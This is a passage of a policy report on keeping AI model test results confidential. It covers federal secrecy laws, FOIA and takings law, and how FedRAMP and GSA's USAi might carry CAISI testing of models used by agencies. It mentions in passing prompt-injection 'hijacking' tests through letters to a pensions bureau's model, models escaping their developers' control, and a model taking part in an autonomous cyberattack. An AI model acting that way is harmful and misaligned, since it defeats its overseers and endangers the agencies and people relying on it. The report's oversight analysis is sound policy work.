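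### Laws that already protect company data

| Law and data covered | Must submission be voluntary? | May regulators use the data? | Who else may see it? | Penalty for officials who disclose it | How it has worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002: security of critical infrastructure | Yes | Only for infrastructure security or criminal cases, unless the company consents | Congress, its auditors, and state and local governments | Fine, up to a year in prison, and loss of job | Companies were slow to use it at first |
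| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015: signs of attacks, and defences | Yes | Not for enforcement, but it may inform cybersecurity rules | Other agencies, for listed purposes | Agency sanctions | Sharing has continued despite lapses |
| Defense Production Act: information the government demands for national defence | No | No general ban | Anyone, if the president finds that secrecy harms national defence | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison | Long used for surveys of defence suppliers |
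| Aviation safety law: voluntary safety reports and flight data | Yes | Yes, to correct hazards | Other agencies; the public may get data without names | None of its own | Much data, but regulators have missed warnings in it |
| Drug law: trade secrets in applications | No | Yes | Congress and courts; the public sees reviews of approved drugs | Fine and up to a year in prison | Reviews are public, though researchers have wanted fuller trial data |
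| Pesticide law: formulas and manufacturing methods | No | Yes | Government contractors; the public sees most safety results | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison | Safety results are public, but disputes over secret ingredients persist |

The 2002 act gives the strongest protection to the information it covers. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), the president's original proposal concerned only vulnerabilities, and Congress went well beyond it, adding safeguards that industry had asked for. The act protects even the name of the company that sent the information. But the company must mark its documents with a statement that it expects protection, and the U.S. Code (2024) lets the government use information it obtains independently. The act would therefore probably not cover a hijacking rate that CAISI measured itself.

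The 2015 act comes closer to protecting data from cyber tests, though it doesn't cover tests of biological knowledge. It protects "cyber threat indicators", which include security flaws and ways of getting past a defence. A letter that hijacks the pensions bureau's model could plausibly count if the developer sent it to the government. The act also cites Exemption 3 and requires agencies to withhold indicators "without discretion".

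The 2015 act's main weakness is that it keeps expiring. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it on November 12 (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*, 2025). It lapsed again on January 30, 2026, and Trump signed a renewal four days later (Orrick, *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*, 2026). In early December it was in force under a stopgap that runs only to December 11. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

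A long renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it because he wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat data, says he has not seen "too much change" in sharing, but he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting. Information that companies shared before a lapse stays protected, but a developer deciding whether to share a new file cannot be sure what the law will be next month.

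The aviation law shows that collecting safety data in confidence does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators reviewed voluntary reports and other federal data. They found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near the same airport more than 15,000 times in about three years. The Federal Aviation Administration could have seen the pattern earlier, but few people outside the government were in a position to notice it.

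### Information given to win a contract

Under the voluntary-sharing laws, companies tell the government things it could not otherwise learn, and in return the government keeps that information secret. A testing condition changes that exchange, because a developer shares its model in order to sell to the government.

The 2002 act defines a submission as voluntary if the agency has not used "legal authority to compel" it. The invented Federal Pensions Bureau could argue that it compels nobody, since Ellery is free not to bid. But once Ellery wins, the bureau can enforce the testing clause, which looks much more like compulsion. The act also excludes information that officials rely on for licences and permits. An access-only condition probably avoids that exclusion, but one requiring a "greenlight for release" might not.

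The 2015 act is more explicit. The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* provides that nothing in the act lets an agency make a contract depend on a company's handing over a threat indicator. This does not forbid the bureau's testing clause, which would rely on the bureau's purchasing powers. Another provision in the U.S. Code allows for companies supplying indicators under "a statutory or authorized contractual requirement". It is unclear whether the act protects indicators supplied that way, and a developer would want to know before signing.

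These laws also limit what officials may do with the information, but a secrecy law for contract testing has to let the buyer use the results. The purposes listed in the 2015 act include finding vulnerabilities and preventing serious harm, but not choosing between bids. If CAISI received a report under the act showing that Northgate's model was easy to hijack, Northgate might object to the bureau using the report to reject its offer.

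Congress has already protected information that companies must provide. Under a 2022 law, operators of critical infrastructure have to report serious cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The reports are exempt from FOIA, and regulators generally may not use them against the company that sent them, as PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §681e* summarises. The Defense Production Act also protects information that companies are compelled to provide. It would be the quickest protection for test data if the president used it to demand that data, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed for risk reports. But it would protect only information obtained under the act, and a president who wanted to embarrass a developer could lift the protection by deciding that secrecy was against the interest of national defence.

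The drug and pesticide laws are better models for contract testing because they separate a product's secrets from evidence about its safety. When the Food and Drug Administration approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must publish its review within 30 days, with trade secrets removed. The pesticide law makes most safety test results for registered products available to the public but keeps manufacturing methods secret. It also bars officials from knowingly giving a company's data to foreign or multinational competitors. An equivalent rule for AI would make a product's failure rate public but keep its weights and the attacks that work against it secret.

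### When disclosure becomes a taking

The pesticide law reached its present form after a dispute over whether the government must pay for data it publishes. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated a company's health and safety data as property where state law protected them as trade secrets. The Court judged whether publishing the data was a taking by what the government had promised when the company submitted them.

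The Court divided Monsanto's data into three periods:

- **Before October 1972,** the pesticide law had no rule on disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act did not guarantee confidentiality, so Monsanto had no firm expectation of secrecy and no claim.
- **From October 1972 to September 1978,** the law let a company mark data as trade secrets and promised to protect them. If the government later published or used those data against that promise, it could owe compensation.
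- **After September 1978,** the law stated in advance how the government could use and publish data. Monsanto accepted those terms in return for permission to sell its products, so it had no claim.

Boyd, in the *Indiana Law Journal*, likewise reads the *Monsanto* decision as requiring payment where the government had explicitly assured a company of secrecy. The remedy was money, and the Court did not let Monsanto block the disclosure.

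A testing clause fits the third period well if it lists in advance what CAISI will publish. The developer's claim would be even weaker than Monsanto's in one respect, because nobody has a right to a federal contract, which makes it much more clearly a benefit than permission to sell a product. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat the ordinary right to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could trade for property. A law that made testing a condition of selling AI to anyone would be more open to a challenge based on *Horne*.

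The middle period is relevant to models CAISI has already tested, because NIST's unpublished agreements with developers may promise confidentiality. If Congress ordered CAISI to release everything in its files, a developer could seek payment for secrets it had shared under such a promise. The developer would have more trouble claiming that a failure rate CAISI measured was its property. Congress could avoid most of these claims by applying any publication rule only to future tests.

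### Europe, California and the FRONTIER Act

Unlike the American voluntary-sharing laws, the EU AI Act protects information that authorities can demand. Article 78 requires officials and outside experts to respect the confidentiality of trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only what they strictly need to assess a risk. They must protect it against hackers and delete it once they no longer need it, which limits what a later breach could expose. The article does not ban all publication, and a separate EU law on access to documents lets the public request Commission records, subject to exceptions for commercial interests.

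California's SB 53 concerns reports rather than government tests. Large developers must publish their safety plans but may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the original for five years. Reports to the state about serious incidents, and about risks from models used inside a company, are exempt from California's public records law. State officials may pass these reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, while the public gets a yearly summary without names.

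The FRONTIER Act would adopt much of California's approach to redaction. It would also require the under secretary of commerce for AI security to review a redaction within 30 days if a federal or state official thought the developer had removed too much from a verifier's report.

The bill's secrecy clause has a drafting flaw. It exempts verifiers' reports from disclosure under section 552 of title 5, which is all of FOIA, but does not cite paragraph (b)(3), which contains Exemption 3. A requester could argue that the clause fails the 2009 rule, particularly in a court that followed the Ninth Circuit. The bill also has no FOIA exemption for the incident reports developers must file. Officials would have to limit access to those reports to staff who need to know, but that may not satisfy a court that requires language about public disclosure.

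By contrast, a June 2026 House amendment on information sent to the attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission cites the right paragraph (House of Representatives, 2026). It also protects anything officials derive from a submission if it would reveal the submission's substance. Similar wording would help protect CAISI's transcripts and notes, though perhaps not a score on its own.

The FRONTIER Act's clause would not cover CAISI's tests, since it applies only to material the under secretary receives under the bill's verification scheme. Reviving the 2015 act would not be enough either. The draft Great American AI Act would have extended it through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), but the 2015 definitions predate frontier models. Daniel thinks those definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about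 AI, but wants Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which a rival copies a model's abilities by training on its answers.

### A secrecy law for AI tests

A law written for CAISI's tests could use the pesticide law's structure and the 2002 act's rules on congressional access. The wording below is an illustration, not an existing bill.

> CAISI shall withhold the following from the public under section 552(b)(3) of title 5: unpublished weights and code, a model's internal reasoning, attack methods that could still cause harm, and results for unreleased models. This applies whether the developer or CAISI produced the information, and whether the developer shared it voluntarily or to qualify for a contract. Officials may use this information only to test models, decide what the government buys, warn of serious danger or investigate crimes. Congress, its auditors, inspectors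 general and any agency considering the model may see it. For each model an agency uses, CAISI shall publish the version tested, the number of trials and failures in each unclassified test, and whether the developer has fixed the flaws. An official who knowingly discloses protected information without authority may be fined or imprisoned for up to a year. Protection continues if this section expires.

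In the earlier example, the reporter who asked for CAISI's file on Northgate's model would get the score, three failures in 299 trials, but not the three letters. The letters would stay secret even after the developer fixed its model if they still worked on other models. CAISI would have to decide when an attack had become harmless, and it would be tempted never to declare one harmless. Reviews at fixed intervals, perhaps every two years, would make it harder to put off that decision.

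The limit on use would apply only to CAISI's copy, so a regulator investigating fraud could still demand the same records from the developer. Otherwise, a company could hide damaging evidence by giving it to CAISI first.

Developers might still think the law would make too much public. The trade group NetChoice has objected that the audits and data-sharing in the Great American AI Act could put trade secrets at risk, the Washington Examiner reported. Publishing failure rates could also reduce a developer's sales. But buyers would want to see the rates for the same reason, and taxpayers partly fund the sales at stake.

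The opposite objection is that any new secrecy law will hide dangers from people who need to know about them. *An End to Topictivity* (Cramer 2026) criticizes Exemption 3 for letting agencies withhold records because of their topic, however useful the records would be to citizens and journalists. "AI test data" would be such a topic. An official could label an embarrassing result as an attack method, and a requester who had not seen the record would struggle to prove otherwise.

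Giving Congress access solves only part of this problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, the yearly incident report to Congress would be anonymous and aggregated, so members could learn that three models had escaped their developers' control but not whose models they were. Other buyers would depend on what CAISI published. The illustrative law therefore requires the basic results to be published and keeps the list of secrets narrow. It should also explicitly protect whistleblowers, as the 2002 and 2015 acts do, because an employee may be the first person outside CAISI's management to know that a dangerous result is missing from the published figures.

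## Could FedRAMP carry a model testing requirement?

Agencies already share confidential security assessments of cloud services through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which GSA runs. FedRAMP could probably add a record of CAISI's tests to those assessments. But it checks how securely a company runs its service, not what the model inside can do, and its newest rules let a company add a model before anyone outside the company has tested it.

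### How FedRAMP approves a cloud service

Suppose Ellery, the newcomer bidding for the invented pensions contract, wants to offer a chatbot that runs on its own servers. Under FedRAMP's older route, which most approved services have used, the process has six steps:

1. Ellery works out whether a breach would do low, moderate or high damage. The answer determines its baseline, a list of security controls from a NIST catalogue.
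2. Ellery hires an accredited assessor, who tests the controls and writes a report.
3. An agency that wants the service acts as its sponsor. It reviews the report and authorises its own use.
4. FedRAMP reviews the file and lists the service in a public catalogue, the Marketplace.
5. Other agencies use the same file to make their own decisions.
6. Ellery keeps looking for weaknesses and reports to its federal customers, which must monitor the service for as long as they use it.

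In May 2026 FedRAMP began calling its own approval a "certification" and replaced its low, moderate and high levels with Classes B, C and D, which roughly match them. It also added an entry level, Class A.

### From a budget memo to a law

According to *FedRAMP History and the Road to 20x*, a blog post by the software vendor Pretorin, OMB, the president's budget office, created FedRAMP in a memorandum of December 8, 2011, because agencies were separately assessing the same cloud services. Tillipman writes that the programme soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government. Congress did not put it into law until December 23, 2022.

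The FedRAMP Authorization Act requires agencies to presume that an existing assessment is good enough. The text published by FedRAMP repeals the Act's sections on the programme on December 23, 2027, five years after enactment. MeriTalk reports that they expire about three months earlier, at the end of fiscal 2027.

Companies do not always need FedRAMP approval to win a contract. In July 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs told its staff not to demand existing certification from bidders, to avoid delaying purchases of critical systems. A winning company must submit its security documents after the award, according to *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards 2026). A testing condition could likewise require the test before use rather than before the bid, as in the sample clause for the pensions bureau.

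### Slow for 13 years, then faster

In its first 13 years, FedRAMP approved little more than 350 services. FedRAMP (2025) described itself as "a program operating in crisis" in autumn 2024. At that time, final approval took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. Almost 90 services were waiting, and the programme planned to finish only 50 that year. A company starting from scratch could expect the whole process to take two or three years if it found a sponsor.

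Companies without federal customers had the hardest time finding an agency sponsor. Sponsoring a service took so much staff time that several agencies never did it. Many companies also built a separate government version of their product, which cost more and often worked worse. A large supplier could spread these costs over many contracts, but Ellery doesn't have any yet.

The cost is harder to establish than the delay. Commonly quoted estimates for the older route range from several hundred thousand dollars to a few million, depending heavily on the size of the service. In January 2026, FedRAMP asked for comments on a proposal about reporting assessment costs.

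In fiscal 2025 FedRAMP moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog and cleared it. It completed 144 authorisations, according to its official timeline, and cut final review to under 30 days. It gained some of this speed by checking less, as reviewers stopped trying to remove every risk and focused on giving agencies enough information to judge the risks themselves.

In March 2025, GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a new route that does not require companies to have a sponsor. It replaces long written descriptions of controls with measurable security indicators, many of which software can check automatically. The first pilot drew 26 complete submissions, but FedRAMP reviewed only 13 before the pilot ended, partly because of a government shutdown, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*.

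The new route, 20x, opened more widely in summer 2026. By November 22, the Marketplace listed 557 certified services, 37 of them through 20x, so most of the recent growth came through the older route. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) sets June 11, 2027 as the last day for new applications under the older route.

FedRAMP had problems besides speed. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, found that the programme had approved a Microsoft product for sensitive government data even though its reviewers could not vouch for the product's security. Microsoft had not fully explained how it protected data moving between servers. Companies under review also hire and pay their own outside assessors.

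*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) reports that FedRAMP's office was an early target of the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. In September 2025, the office had nearly ten full-time vacancies and called hiring its biggest risk. If it had to interpret CAISI's results, it would also need AI specialists.

### What FedRAMP examined in AI products

In August 2025 FedRAMP moved AI chatbots for federal workers to the front of the queue. FedRAMP (2025) set five entry criteria, none of them about what a model can do. A product had to:

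- have business features such as single sign-on;
- keep customers' data separate;
- be available through GSA's standing contracts;
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months;
- have demand from at least five major agencies, or a recommendation from the council of agencies' chief information officers.

The last criterion favours companies that agencies already know. OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the list and was due to finish at the low level by early November 2025. The government shutdown began on October 1 and lasted about six weeks. In December, GSA still expected the first three AI approvals in January (*AI in Action*, 2025). On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced approval at the moderate level.

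Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reports where the main AI products stood in early November:

| Product | 20x status | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | Fully certified | C |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API Platform | Certified in the pilot | C |
| Gemini for Government | Certified in the pilot | B |
| Anthropic's product | In process | – |

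Agencies could also use Claude through larger companies' approved clouds, so Anthropic's place in the table does not mean they lacked access to it. Perplexity earned the first full Class C certification without any announced agreement with CAISI.

OpenAI says the evidence in its own review consisted of security indicators, automated checks, and ongoing information about how it runs the service. These matter to a pensions office, because a safe model on a badly protected server could still leak claimants' files. But OpenAI mentions no test of whether the model would help with a cyberattack or follow instructions hidden in a letter.

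In August 2026, agencies gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through the already approved ChatGPT service. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of those models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack only weeks earlier. The attack showed that buyers can learn little about a model from the FedRAMP certificate of the service that runs it. FedRAMP had not necessarily made a mistake, since the attack did not show that ChatGPT's servers were insecure.

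### Is FedRAMP a good precedent?

CAISI testing would benefit most from FedRAMP's practice of reusing one assessment for many buyers. In fiscal 2025, agencies reused existing assessments for 350 new authorisations.

Reuse is not automatic, because agencies may still ask for more than the existing file contains. In 2025 the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, was trying to persuade them to trust one another's work, according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025). Sharing can also leave a service poorly monitored. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office told the State Department, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration to fully implement continuous monitoring of their cloud services. It made 12 recommendations in all, according to Edwards's *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal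 Cloud Security Practices* (2026).

FedRAMP also separates testing from the decision to use a product. The Federation of American Scientists cites this separation as the template for its proposal to have research centres assess frontier models, which would avoid the conflict of interest that Dudley and Burke describe.

The comparison is weaker on standards. FedRAMP could start from NIST's existing security controls, and an assessor can check whether a service encrypts its files. Evaluators have no equally settled standards for frontier models, and the right standard depends on what each agency will use a model for.

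Models also change much faster than most cloud services did when FedRAMP began. A software trade group complained in 2023 that FedRAMP approval of a single significant change often took 4 to 12 months, long enough for a developer to replace its model.

Secrecy is the other big difference. FedRAMP's requirements are public, but Tillipman points out that any requirement resulting from Trump's June order would depend on a classified standard.

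### Adding a CAISI record

FedRAMP could include CAISI's tests without issuing a pass mark. For each model a certified AI service uses, the Marketplace could show the date CAISI received the model and the basic results that the illustrative secrecy law would make public, such as the number of trials and failures. Agencies could read the sensitive results under FedRAMP's existing confidentiality arrangements, and officials with clearances could get classified findings separately.

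The Marketplace's product pages already have a suitable place to link to CAISI's records. Since November 2, 2026, they have listed the outside resources each service depends on and how it uses them. If Northgate, the reseller, built its pensions assistant on another company's model, the assistant's page could link to CAISI's record for that model. Companies now host much of their own assessment data, as OpenAI does in an online portal, but CAISI should host its own record so that a developer cannot leave out a bad result.

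FedRAMP has also considered relying on other bodies' work. Its January 2026 proposals included an entry-level listing linked to assessments under outside frameworks, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* (2026). A CAISI test, by contrast, would supplement the security review rather than replace part of it.

A voluntary record would probably need no new law. FedRAMP plans to revise its rules every year, according to FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*, so it could add the record in the 2027 edition. A compulsory record would face three legal obstacles:

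- **Scope:** The 2022 act covers security assessments of cloud services that handle unclassified information. Hijacking tests fit that purpose, because a hijacked model could leak the information. Tests of help with biological weapons do not fit well, and Congress would probably have to widen the act to require them.
- **Updates:** OMB's 2024 memorandum on FedRAMP wants companies to deploy changes without advance approval. OMB would need to make an exception if CAISI had to test a new model before agencies used it.
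- **Extra requirements:** In draft rules from May 2026, FedRAMP (2026) would bar agencies from adding security requirements to a certified service unless the agency's head or a delegate found a "demonstrable need". The pensions bureau might need such a finding even for the hijacking test in its own clause.

Congress could settle all three when it decides whether to renew the act. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, has said that Congress should use the renewal to review the programme. If the act lapsed, OMB could probably keep FedRAMP going by memorandum, as it did before 2022, but agencies would no longer have a statutory duty to presume that existing assessments are adequate.

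Any such rule would also apply only where FedRAMP does. It would not cover a Llama model that an agency downloads and runs on its own computers, or services on classified networks. A separate contract clause would have to cover both.

### What happens when the model changes?

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts updates by their effect on security. Adding a model to an approved AI service is normally an "adaptive" change if no new service gets access to federal data, and the company tells its customers within ten business days after finishing the change. A new AI feature that uses federal data differently is a "transformative" change, and the company must announce its plans at least 30 business days beforehand.

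These rules make sense for data protection, since a new model on the same servers may not change who can read a file. They don't suit model testing, because the new model may be much better at hacking or easier to hijack. The last column below shows one way to adapt them.

| Change | Current notice | Possible rule for CAISI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Routine repair | None | No new test |
| New model in an approved service | Within 10 business days afterwards | Give CAISI access 30 business days before agencies use it |
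| AI feature that uses federal data in a new way | At least 30 business days before, with further notices | Give CAISI access to the complete product during the notice period |
| Emergency repair | Afterwards | Install at once and test later |

Thirty business days is six weeks. If a developer released four major models a year and gave each to CAISI only on launch day, agencies would spend 24 weeks a year waiting for models the public already had. Testing before release would remove most of that delay, at least for developers that already work with CAISI.

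FedRAMP has been trying to end delays. In *Delivering Significant Change* (2026), it says it wants the government to have the latest capabilities "without undue delay". Officials could reasonably object that keeping an old model in use while a new one is tested has risks too, especially if the new one is harder to hijack. As a compromise, agencies could use the new model for low-risk work until testing is complete.

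Withdrawing a service's certification could interrupt work at every agency that uses it, so FedRAMP would also need a milder penalty. It already marks services that are fixing serious problems, and under a formal corrective plan it can require a company to get approval before making further changes. FedRAMP could reserve these plans for developers that repeatedly added models without giving CAISI access.

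### The lighter route through USAi

CAISI and GSA have already begun something less demanding. Their March 18, 2026 memorandum concerns USAi, the trial platform for AI models that GSA launched in 2025.

CAISI agreed to give GSA testing tools and advise it on methods. GSA says this will help it evaluate advanced models, choose and interpret benchmarks, and run hands-on tests in real federal work. GSA contributes the platform and its contacts across government. CAISI and GSA also plan to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says these will cover assessments before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards.

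Under the GSA memorandum, "pre-deployment" means before an agency starts using a model, while under CAISI's agreements with developers it usually means before the public can use the model. Neither announcement requires developers to share unreleased models or CAISI to test every model on USAi, and neither sets a deadline, budget or minimum number of tests.

USAi had grown to more than 25 agencies by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 by the end of the year, according to Bordoloi's *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (2026). The memorandum can't account for much of that growth, since the platform was already running and free to agencies. GSA has since moved to charge for it, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*. This might discourage smaller offices. No guideline, checklist or test result from the partnership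 appears to be public yet.

The pensions bureau could still use USAi to compare models on old claim files, with CAISI advising on how many files to use and how to score the summaries. CAISI could add results from hijacking tests of the same models, so officials could consider both accuracy and security before choosing. This would need no new law or change to FedRAMP, and Ellery's bid would not depend on CAISI finishing a test in time.

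A developer could still decline to give CAISI a version with reduced safeguards, and an agency could buy a model through OneGov without looking at USAi. The five developers that already cooperate with CAISI probably would not change their behaviour. GSA could also show on USAi which models CAISI has tested, which would encourage buyers to favour them.
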